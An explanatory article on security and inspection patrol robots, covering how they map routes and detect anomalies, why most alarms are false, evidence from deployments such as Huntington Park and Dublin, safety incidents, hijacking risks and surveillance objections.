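Wheeled robots patrol offices, shopping centres and car parks. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes machines about five feet tall that move through offices at three miles an hour, looking for anything from broken fire alarms to suspicious activity. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, the K5 from the American company Knightscope carries ordinary cameras, a thermal camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The product page for SMP Robotics' *Argus S5.3 Autonomous Security Patrol Robot* lists six panoramic cameras and a zoom camera that also records heat.

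Robot dogs can also climb kerbs and steps. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Boston Dynamics' own count of more than 1,500 Spot robots with customers. The main commercial use of four-legged robots is inspection and monitoring, for instance on oil platforms and in mines, according to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026). A robot looking for an overheated pipe faces much the same problem as one looking for an open gate, so inspection studies are also useful for understanding security robots.

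Drones can reach a distant corner of a site quickly. Asylon Robotics' *Security Automation* (2024) describes a product range that combines a robot dog, a security drone and a remote operations centre. *Кот в шоке, воры в растерянности* (Antipov, 2026) reported in November that a new home drone from Amazon's Ring flies through the rooms after an alarm and shows the owner what is happening.

### One patrol from start to finish

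*Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog that patrols a housing estate. It looks for blocked fire lanes, standing water and overflowing bins, and a guard robot could follow the same steps to look for burglars.

An operator first leads the robot around the estate while its lidar and motion sensors record the surroundings, and software turns the recording into a three-dimensional map. The property staff then choose the places the robot should check (eight in the published example), and a planning program joins them into a route.

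On each round, the robot works out where it is by matching its laser scan to the map. Outdoors, its position error stayed below 10 cm. It makes short detours around pedestrians and parked cars, and if it finds no way through, it stops and reports the problem.

Some robots need less equipment to repeat a route. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) describes a method in which an operator guides the robot along the path once. Afterwards, the robot compares its camera view with the view it stored at the same distance from the start. If the scene appears shifted to one side, the robot steers to reduce the shift. This simple method works well until the place looks very different than it did on the first run.

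Doors are an obstacle for robots. *Autonomous robots access management in industry* reports a successful trial at a power plant in Ireland, where the lock maker dormakaba and two partners let an inspection robot through the plant's doors. Such a robot effectively carries a key, so the site has to protect the robot accordingly.

At each stop, the robot dog on the estate takes pictures in every direction and labels them with its position and the time. Other robots also detect heat and sound. For example, *Communication Architecture for Autonomous Power-to-X Platforms* (2025) describes a robot dog that uses thermal cameras and microphones to find overheated pipes and gas leaks on offshore platforms.

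The pictures from the estate go to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. Its output follows a fixed format that lists the type of hazard, its severity, the evidence and the location. Software then alerts the staff through an office messaging app, and a person checks the alert before anyone opens a work order. If the person corrects the model, the system keeps both the correction and the original answer. The model doesn't directly control the robot's legs, so a misread picture can't make the robot walk into a wall.

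The robot found 95% of overflowing bins and blocked fire passages, 88% of standing water and 85% of damaged facilities, with false positives below 5%. Yan and colleagues don't say how many images these figures are based on. They also report that the robot missed less than 5% of hazards overall, which is hard to reconcile with the other results, since it missed 5% even in its best categories.

### Fixed rules

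The simplest detector is a rule that somebody writes in advance. Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGuard ASF*, give one for intruders in a factory that runs without staff:

Alert = restricted zone AND outside permitted hours AND person not authorised

The robot raises an alarm only if all three conditions hold, so a stranger who walks into the restricted zone during permitted hours doesn't set it off, and neither does an authorised employee who comes at midnight to steal something. A manager can at least spot these gaps by reading the rule, which is much harder with a learned model.

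The third condition is the least certain because the robot has to recognise people. It compares a person's appearance with stored pictures of authorised staff and accepts a similarity of 0.7 or more. A higher threshold would flag more strangers but also more employees. The K5 that Huntington Park, California, leased in 2018 instead compared faces and number plates with police lists of wanted people and sent an alert if it found a match.

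Rules also work for temperature. Canh and colleagues store a thermal image of each inspection point in normal operation, and the robot raises an alert if any part is more than 15°C warmer than in that image. It then tracks the temperature over time, because a pipe that warms up briefly may be harmless.

One study reports that 97.1% of its system's intruder alarms were correct and that the system caught 94.8% of intruders. For unusual heat, the figures were 89.5% and 93.6%. These results are weaker than they look because the tests took place largely in a simulated factory. The hardware list for the real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, doesn't include a thermal camera. The study also gives a success rate of 88% for 20 intruder trials, which is impossible because 88% of 20 is 17.6.

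### What has changed since the last round?

A robot can also compare a place with how it looked on an earlier patrol. *Argos* (2026) defines this task for two visits along different paths. The software marks new objects, such as a box, in the new images, but it has to mark a missing fire extinguisher in the old images because the new ones show only an empty wall.

Most differences between two pictures don't matter. *StateScribe* (2026), a tool that tells people what has changed in places they revisit, instructs its model to ignore a long list of things, including shadows, glare, a different camera angle, objects that have moved slightly, and people. The model is told to count a false report as 100 times worse than a missed change. A security robot would need to ignore changes in light and shadow too, but it would have to notice people.

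A robot can also use records of past patrols to answer questions. In *ReSight* (2026), a user asked how far a robot had walked on a patrol. A version that searched the stored images estimated 92.7 metres, while one that measured the path through 501 stored positions calculated 111.0 metres. In another test, the robot found two phone booths in its records, went back to both and reported that they were empty. A guard could use such a robot to check a report of an open door without walking there.

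### Scoring how unusual an image is

Learned detectors score how much each new observation differs from examples of normal conditions, because nobody can write a rule for everything that might go wrong.

One way to do this is to measure the distance to the nearest normal example. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses this score for a robot that reaches for a door handle:

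s = the smallest of d(z, z₁), d(z, z₂), …, d(z, zₙ)

Raise an alarm if s > τ

- z is the list of numbers for the new image.
- z₁ to zₙ are the lists for n stored images of normal conditions.
- d is the distance between two lists.
- τ is the threshold.

A common way to choose the threshold is to score images known to be normal. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 normal images score 0.30 or less. A threshold of 0.30 then gives about 1% false alarms, as long as conditions stay the same. If the nearest match to tonight's picture of the loading bay is 0.42 away, the robot raises an alarm. The 1,000 images should come from different patrols than the stored ones, because pictures taken a moment apart are nearly identical. Their scores would be misleadingly small, and the threshold would be too low.

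Another possible score is reconstruction error, the difference between an image and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An autoencoder is a model that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. If it has learned only from normal images, it should rebuild an empty corridor well and a corridor with a fallen shelf badly. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on more than 200,000 labelled frames from robots' cameras.

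How well anomaly detection works depends heavily on the place. *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.93 for a drone in a factory but only 0.72 for a wheeled robot in university corridors. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding a few real anomalies to the training data can help. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) reports that this significantly improved detection for an indoor patrol.

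Reconstruction can also fail to reveal a problem because the model rebuilds abnormal images too well. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used gauge-inspection videos and a Spot robot to develop software meant to recognise a good view of a gauge, a familiar problem such as a blocked view, or something new such as glare. When the software used reconstruction error as its score, it classified fewer than half of the 135 test videos correctly. The underlying model had learned to rebuild images of all kinds, including the bad ones.

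A different score worked much better. The software predicted the next video frame in compressed form and measured how far the real frame differed from the prediction. This method was right about 91% of the time for all three classes, usually a few seconds before a human observer noticed the problem. But a slightly higher threshold cut the share of new problems the software recognised from 91% to 77%. In the live demonstration, one check took about three minutes, mostly because the images had to travel to an outside computer. That is acceptable for a gauge but may be too slow to catch a burglar. The study also tested only views of gauges, so it didn't measure how well the method detects intruders.

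### Unusual combinations of ordinary things

A distance score can find an object that is new to the site, but it often misses familiar objects in the wrong combination. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, tested this in simulated driving scenes with examples such as a stop sign on a billboard. Their best version caught 44% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 17% of normal frames. GPT-4o, a general model that could view the whole scene, caught 33% and wrongly flagged 3%. Ronecker and colleagues concluded that their simpler version reacted mainly to things that looked new, including odd patches of vegetation. A patrol robot that has stored many pictures of ladders and fences might likewise fail to flag a ladder leaning against the fence at night.

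Movement matters too, since a person lying on the floor may have just fallen. *Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026) tested a model trained on fixed security cameras, without further training, on video from a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Its AUC was 0.74 for a person falling and 0.85 for one jumping. These results are encouraging because the robot's camera is at knee height and shakes as it moves, but the test consisted of two clips of about seven seconds each.

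### Describing the scene in words

A vision-language model can use general knowledge, such as what ladders are for. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small patrol robot that used one model to caption each picture and another to classify it as hazardous, in conflict with the robot's task, or clear. The robot could respond with a siren, a warning or a simulated phone call.

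The system was right in 114 of 125 trials, or 91.2%. However, the anomalies were large printed pictures that filled most of the robot's view, which are much easier to spot than a real bag in a dim corner. Alerts took between 2.5 and 25 seconds. An office patrol robot moving at three miles an hour would travel about 34 metres before the slowest alert.

In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by sending a wheeled robot along ten campus routes, once by day and once by night, while 22 student actors staged fights, thefts, falls and other events among ordinary passers-by. Three annotators labelled the 470 minutes of video in 30-second segments, and 379 of the 1,183 segments contained an event.

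The researchers compared three detectors. HolmesVAD is a specialised model for detecting unusual events in video, and Gemini 2.0 is a general-purpose model from Google. Their own system, MRVS, added object tracking and a list of relevant events to Gemini. As in the PROTEA tests, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of events that were detected.

| Detector | Day: precision / recall | Night: precision / recall |
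|---|---|---|
| HolmesVAD | 22% / 1% | 7% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 77% / 35% | 62% / 37% |
| MRVS | 51% / 53% | 44% / 79% |

The specialised model found almost nothing. MRVS found more events than plain Gemini, partly because it raised many more alarms. Zhou and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms, since officers can dismiss them but can't respond to an event they never see. Newer general models may do better than Gemini 2.0, although nobody appears to have repeated this test with one.

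### Why most alarms are false

These precision figures would be much lower on a real patrol because incidents are rarer there. Nearly a third of the test segments contained a staged event, while a real site may go for weeks without a fight or a theft.

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 checks and only one of them coincides with a real incident. Its detector catches 95% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of normal scenes:

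- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Correct alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Catching every incident would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave ten false alarms and raise the share to nearly 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal scene in 10,500.

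The campus results give a rougher estimate for an actual system. They imply that MRVS flagged about a third of the segments in which nothing was happening. Since a new segment began every 25 seconds, that would mean almost 400 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, or one every 73 seconds. Plain Gemini would raise about 84 false alarms in the same shift, but it found only about a third of the events.

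A second look can remove many false alarms. Suppose another sensor checks every alarm in the first example, wrongly confirming 5% of the 100 false alarms and correctly confirming 95% of real incidents. About five false alarms remain, and the share of alarms that are real rises to 15%. This works only if the sensors make different mistakes. A moving shadow may fool two ordinary cameras at once, but a thermal camera probably won't react to it. A robot can also move to get a second look, which a camera on a wall can't do. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* suggests that an inspection robot could look at a doubtful gauge from another angle and check the related valve before it files a report.

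### Being there when it happens

No detector can find something that happens while the robot is elsewhere. If a robot passes a spot once an hour and an event there lasts five minutes, the chance that the robot passes during the event is:

5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8%

If the detector catches 95% of what the robot sees, the overall chance of detection is just under 8%. An hourly visit is realistic for a fairly small site. The robot dog on the housing estate took up to 60 minutes to complete a round and could run for just over three hours between charges.

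Twelve robots spaced evenly along the route would pass the spot every five minutes, but that is an expensive way to watch one door. A burglar can also exploit a regular schedule, because after seeing the robot pass, they know it won't return for almost an hour. Varying the times makes the gap harder to predict, but unless the robot makes more rounds, its average chance of catching a five-minute event stays about the same.

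Patrols are much better at finding problems that last. If somebody breaks a lock and leaves, a robot that passes the door every hour will reach it within 60 minutes, and after 30 minutes on average. The same is true of a leaking pipe or a blocked fire exit. This may be why inspection has become such a large market for these robots.

Better routes shorten the time between a robot's visits to each part of a site. *Fast-Revisit Coverage Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Patrol Robots* (Kachavarapu, Doernbach and Gerndt, 2025) describes planning software that first picks points from which the robot's camera can cover as much of the site as possible, then searches for a path that returns to each point quickly. The researchers tested it in simulation. Software can also monitor the patrol itself. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) describes a monitor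 that tracks how uncertain the state of each part of the site has become since the last visit. In one test, a robot lingered in part of a maze and neglected two areas, and the monitor gave a warning before the uncertainty in either area passed its limit.

### Cameras that stay put and people who check

A fixed camera pointed at the door records all five minutes of the event and is usually the better choice for a few important spots. But the police officers Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that fixed cameras leave gaps between junctions, on footpaths and along rural roads, and that some traffic cameras show live pictures without recording them. *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol* (2025) points out that patrol robots also suit places without power or communications for fixed equipment.

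Fixed cameras and a patrolling robot work well together because the robot no longer has to be passing by chance when something happens. If a camera detects movement 200 metres from the robot, the robot can get there in about two and a half minutes at three miles an hour, halfway through a five-minute event. But constant watching adds false alarms. Ten cameras that each check their view once a minute make 14,400 checks a day, and if 1% of those checks wrongly report a problem, they raise 144 false alarms.

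A person has to check all of these alarms. In the campus study, nine officers tried MRVS and felt that, despite its mistakes, it saved them a lot of work compared with watching whole recordings. Each alarm came with a picture, a reason and a confidence level, and most of the officers said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance. However, they were reviewing recorded video, and a guard who gets a false alarm every 73 seconds through the night may soon stop looking carefully. The officers also noticed that the system tended to miss events that were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture, so a person who checks only the alarms will miss those events too.

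### An anomaly is not always a threat

Like the detectors that monitor a robot's own network traffic, a patrol robot will flag many harmless changes, such as a delivery van at an unusual hour, a lost visitor or a balloon drifting through a lobby. A hot pipe is unusual and dangerous, but it is a hazard rather than a threat, so the robot should call an engineer instead of a guard.

Some threats look normal. An employee who walks out with a stolen laptop in a rucksack looks like any other employee going home. A model that learned from earlier patrols could also treat a problem as normal, for example if a fire door was already propped open when the robot recorded its first images.

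The officers in the campus study also said that context matters. A parked car might be there for a delivery or a burglary, and a group that is welcome in a public square may be trespassing on private land. The officers judged 38 kinds of event worth detecting, from shootings to loitering and wearing a face mask. They agreed least about how important and urgent the events in the middle of the list were. Some wanted the system to record illegal parking but not send an alert every time. The officers asked for a list that each police force could adjust, and for the system to explain why it had flagged something so that an officer who knew the place could judge whether it mattered.

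## Do security robots protect people?

Security robots have recorded some useful video and made some visitors feel safer, but nobody has shown that they reduce crime. Many American customers have stopped using them, while others renew their leases year after year. The robots are known to have hurt very few people. There is much less public information about how well they resist interference, which matters because a site owner may keep trusting a robot that an intruder controls.

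### How many have stopped patrolling?

In August 2026, the nonprofit newsroom Proof News reported finding at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, the version published with partner site 404 Media.

Thirteen out of 21 is 62%, but this isn't a failure rate, because a disappointing one-month test counts the same as a lease that ran for years, and some contracts signed since 2015 would have run out anyway. The count also leaves out most customers. NBC News' *Security robots expand across U.S., with few tangible results* (2021) reports that Knightscope alone had 52 robots with 23 clients at the end of 2020. The company had 30 clients four years earlier and said it kept 85% of its clients. If that is an annual rate, about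 16 of the 30 would have remained, and about seven of the 23 would have been new.

Satisfied customers, and those who want no publicity, rarely make the news. BriefGlance's *Knightscope Secures $2M in Contracts, Expanding Autonomous Security Footprint*, a summary of a company announcement, lists renewals for 21 robots and mentions a health system in its ninth consecutive year as a customer.

### Four trials that ended

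Dublin, Ohio, put a Knightscope robot in a parking garage in July 2025 and sent it back less than ten months later. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. The city had paid $128,080 for two robots for a year but never deployed the second, which was meant for a park. An expected refund would bring the cost of the trial down to $67,548.

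American security guards earn about $40,000 a year on average. At that rate, the money Dublin spent on the robot could have paid a guard's wages for about 12 hours a day over the same period, though a guard company would have charged more. The city said only that the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". The robot's record of no incidents is hard to interpret, because it may have missed crimes or there may have been none to find.

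New York City used a Knightscope robot overnight at the Times Square subway station in a trial that ended in 2024. By the end, the robot was reportedly sitting unused in an empty shop. The city didn't tell Proof News why it had not renewed the contract.

San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024, then turned down a one-year lease for $21,000. A spokesperson said that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and that it responded poorly when a door alarm sounded. The lease came to about $2.40 an hour around the clock, so price was probably not the main objection.

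Salem, Oregon, used three robots from another company, Daxbot, to discourage trespassing in a downtown garage. They recorded number plates, photographed badly parked cars and shared data with the police. The city ended the three-month trial in April 2026, saying it had no more money for robot security. Complaints about the garage then fell sharply. A police sergeant thought new traffic-calming devices or a lasting effect of the patrols might explain the drop. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that removing the robots reduced complaints, but it can't rule out these other explanations.

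### Who is still buying?

Large sites are using security robots. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in October that the guard company Securitas had signed a five-year, $17 million contract with Asylon covering 26 robot dogs and drones for an American infrastructure organisation. That is about $131,000 per machine per year, but the price also includes software and human teams.

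In February 2026, Knightscope paid about $18 million for Event Risk, a company that supplies armed and unarmed guards. Knightscope (2026) argues that companies selling only technology usually have no licensed staff who can respond in person. Knightscope's K5 robot is unarmed and has always relied on people to respond. In eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun*, an early article about the robot, the company explained that a person has to look at each alert and respond if necessary. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company near Columbus, told Proof News that robots can't calm down a tense situation.

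The company has also started making the K7, an off-road robot. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Introduces K7 Autonomous Security Robot for Wide-Area Outdoor Patrol* says it is intended for fence lines, logistics yards and industrial sites. These places suit a robot better than a shopping centre because they are large and few young children go there.

Knightscope (2026) counts about $27 million in renewals, bookings and awards since May, without separating robots from guards. But its finances are weak. It lost $11.8 million in the third quarter and ended it with $6.8 million in cash. On 2 December, Knightscope (2026) announced that it would cut its operating cash costs by about $24 million a year. 404 Media puts the company's debt at $273 million, but seems to have confused debt with past losses. The balance sheet on edgar.tools shows about $13 million in liabilities and $227 million in accumulated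 losses at the end of 2025. Weak finances matter to customers because a robot may stop getting security updates if its maker goes out of business.

Industrial inspection, already the main commercial use of four-legged robots, is easier to evaluate than security. An engineer can check the pipe to confirm a reported leak and count the leaks found in a year, but nobody can count the burglars a robot deterred.

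### Did crime fall in Huntington Park?

The best-known claim that security robots deter crime comes from Huntington Park, California, where police put a K5 in the city's largest park in June 2019. Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces the police department's analysis, which compares June to December 2018 with the same months of 2019.

| Police activity in the park | 2018, no robot | 2019, with robot | Change |
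|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded entries | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

The fall in crime reports is probably more than chance. If each of the 74 reports had been equally likely to come from either year, a split this uneven would happen about once in 70 times. But the police compared the park only with itself a year earlier, so anything else that changed could explain the fall.

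Comparing Huntington Park with a similar park that had no robot would have helped show how much of the drop was due to the K5. Suppose, with invented figures, that reports at the other park fell by 40%, from 50 to 30. The same drop at Huntington Park would have left about 29 reports, so only roughly three fewer reports, instead of 22, could be attributed to the robot. The city had also chosen this park after residents complained about safety, and places that get help during a bad spell often improve even if the help does nothing.

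The other figures are even weaker evidence. The 27% rise in arrests amounts to three more arrests. Officers decide when to write citations, so a large drop may mean that they spent less time in the park. In 2021, NBC News asked police chief Cosme Lozano about arrests made because of the robot. He said there hadn't been many and mentioned vandalism against the robot itself, which had happened twice in two years.

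The police analysis describes the K5 as "operating at full capacity" during the comparison, but NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reported that only Knightscope could watch the live video and that construction of a swimming centre had blocked part of the robot's route. The construction may also have kept some visitors away. If the robot did reduce crime in those months, it probably did so by being visible.

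Despite this, the 46% figure continued to spread. National Geographic (2021) carried it in an advertisement paid for by Knightscope, and Knightscope's *It's All About the Results!* (2026) still uses it. The same sales sheet reports that crime fell by 99% at a San Francisco parking structure and that a Las Vegas housing complex dropped off the police's top-10 list for emergency calls, but it gives no comparison sites. The Las Vegas landlord had started a wider programme against crime when it leased the robot, and a police spokesman told NBC News, "I cannot say it was due to the robot." The landlord's spokeswoman had seen no dramatic change since the robot arrived, though she still thought it a great tool. Asylon's customers have reportedly seen crime indices fall by 13%, but that figure also has no stated comparison.

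A company with dozens of sites could run a proper test by randomly choosing which car parks get a robot first and counting incidents at all of them over the same months. It could also count incidents in the surrounding streets, in case thieves move there.

There is better evidence that robots record useful video. A casino near San Diego told NBC News that a robot's video had prevented a lawsuit from a woman who fell and blamed the casino. The National Geographic advertisement describes an assault at a corporate campus that a K5 filmed and the fixed cameras missed. But clear video doesn't always lead to an arrest. In Hayward, California, the police arrested nobody after a K5 clearly recorded the man who knocked it over in a city garage. Hayward spent more than $137,000 on the robot in two years.

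### The button that didn't reach the police

Knightscope's Stacy Stephens told NBC News in 2019 that a robot deters people partly because they don't know what it can do. They may imagine something alarming and go elsewhere. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compares the K5 to a "roving scarecrow".

Uncertainty about what a robot can do is less useful to someone who needs help. When a fight broke out near the Huntington Park robot in 2019, Cogo Guebara ran to it and pressed its emergency button repeatedly. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, asking visitors to keep the park clean. Her companion called 911, and about 15 minutes later an ambulance crew took away a woman who was bleeding from the head.

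Calls from the button went to Knightscope because the police had not yet connected it. Lozano said the department wasn't advertising the feature for that reason, but the robot had "POLICE" on its body and the park had no sign explaining what it did. A notice saying "call 911" would have been worth posting, even if it made the robot less mysterious. By February 2020, according to Knightscope, the button reached police dispatchers. The robot may still have done some good by reassuring people. A snack-bar worker told NBC News that he felt more comfortable walking to his car at night.

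### Are the guards safe?

On 7 July 2016, a K5 and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. According to Knightscope (2016), the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front corner, the robot stopped, and he fell.

His mother, Tiffany Teng, gave a quite different account in a news report kept by the AI Incident Database. She said the robot hit her son in the head, knocked him down and drove over his right foot while she tried to push it away. Her husband pulled the boy out. She also said he couldn't run backwards. Fortune (2016) reported that his foot swelled but was not broken.

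The most important disagreement between the accounts is whether the robot stopped. Knightscope said its sensors registered no vibration alert, which could mean that the contact was light or that the robot failed to detect it. The swollen foot fits the mother's account better, since a robot that stopped at first contact would be less likely to roll over someone. But even Knightscope's version shows a weakness in steering around people, because the robot has to predict where a person will go next, and toddlers are hard to predict. Stopping well short of the child would have been safer.

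A security guard told the parents that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier, according to The Robot Report (2016), but this is hearsay. Knightscope called the collision a "freakish accident" and apologised.

In 2017, another K5 slipped on steps beside a fountain in Washington, D.C., and fell into the water. Nobody was reported hurt, but anyone sitting on those steps would have been in its way. The current model weighs 420 pounds (190 kg), according to Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*. A low speed makes a collision gentler, but a robot that heavy can still hurt someone if it rolls onto their foot.

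These are only a few incidents, and Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) reports more than 4.4 million "autonomous hours", which suggests that serious injuries are rare. These figures can't give a reliable accident rate, because the hours may include equipment that doesn't move and minor collisions may never become public. The main industrial robot standard doesn't cover wheeled patrol robots, so customers can't use it to check them.

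### What would an intruder gain?

Someone who took control of a K5 could watch a site through its cameras and listen to people nearby. Its maker says the K5 can also read up to 1,200 number plates a minute. *What the Watchbot Sees* explains that the robot collects identifiers from nearby phones and that the police can view or download two weeks of its data through an app. An intruder might therefore need only an officer's login to get that data.

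A burglar with a patrol robot's map and timetable would know when each door goes unwatched. If the building's doors open for the robot, someone who took control of it could also use it to get in. They could use the intercom to give false instructions from a machine with police markings, or drive the robot at someone, which isn't possible with a hijacked wall camera.

Most of the public evidence of such weaknesses concerns Unitree's robots. Its robot dogs had the same Bluetooth flaw as its humanoids, and apparently the same software-update flaw. The company said in 2025 that it had completed most of the Bluetooth fixes. These findings don't show whether the same flaws exist in Boston Dynamics' Spot, which Asylon customises for its patrols, or in the K5, whose defences have had little public scrutiny.

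People can interfere with a security robot without using a computer. They have knocked over K5s in Huntington Park and Hayward, and a cyclist deliberately rode into one. A burglar's accomplice could also delay a K5 by standing in front of it, because it stops or goes around anyone who blocks its path. Making it push through would be dangerous, so it should stop, then alert a guard if the person doesn't move.

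### The surveillance objection

Many people object to security robots even when the robots work as intended. Brian Hofer of the privacy group Secure Justice told Proof News that the result is "a mass surveillance system that is impossible to hide from". In 2021, the New York police returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog after a public outcry. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had accused the police of testing "surveillance ground drones" on low-income communities of colour.

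A security robot may watch people other than those it is supposed to protect. In 2017, a San Francisco animal shelter gave up its K5 security robot after reports that it was using the robot to deter nearby homeless camps. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) reports that the shelter had received hundreds of messages encouraging violence and vandalism against the shelter. The shelter then promised to consult more widely before using such robots.

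Operators reply that the robots reassure the public and that customers can leave the most intrusive features off. Lozano saw "no downside" to the Huntington Park robot. In 2021, his department wasn't using the robot's number-plate reader, heat scanning or phone scanning because it had not properly evaluated them. Officers couldn't watch the live video constantly because their data plan allowed only 100 gigabytes a month. That is enough for about 56 hours at 4 megabits a second, a plausible rate for one high-definition stream. Pima Community College in Arizona left face recognition off its robot because some students who had been brought to the country as children feared deportation.

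These choices do protect people, but a passer-by can't see which features are on, and a new manager or an intruder might turn disabled features back on, so leaving out a sensor is safer than disabling it. Deleting recordings after a day instead of two weeks would also leave much less to steal, but it would erase evidence of a theft that nobody noticed until after the weekend.

The public has more power to get information about a police robot than about a private one, because a shopping centre doesn't have to answer a public records request. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* describes how the site used California's public records law to find out about the Huntington Park robot's scanning equipment.

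### A guard that sees nothing

A security robot that runs over visitors harms the people it is there to protect, even if it resists attackers well. Being safe around visitors isn't enough either, because a robot that is easy to take over can fail without anyone noticing. An attacker could replace its live video with a recording of an empty corridor, add a burglar's face to the list of authorised staff, or send the robot to the far side of the site.

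Changing one setting could stop a security robot from alerting anyone to danger. In the earlier example of a loading bay, the robot raised an alarm because the picture scored 0.42 and the threshold was 0.30. If someone changed the threshold to 0.50, the robot would stay silent at the same scene. It would still patrol its route and greet visitors, and its owner might have sent the human guard home to save money.

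On most nights, an owner expects no alerts from a security robot. Dublin's robot identified no crime in nearly ten months, and a robot with a disabled detector would have produced the same record. False alarms would show that the detector was active, but an intruder could leave those alone and suppress only the alerts about one door.

The owner can test for this by having an employee stage incidents at unannounced times and places. If a working robot detects 95% of staged incidents and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses two in a row is 1 in 400. Two misses in a row are therefore a good reason to send a person on patrol and check the robot's settings. A fixed camera on a separate network should also record each test, so that the owner can compare the footage with the robot's report.
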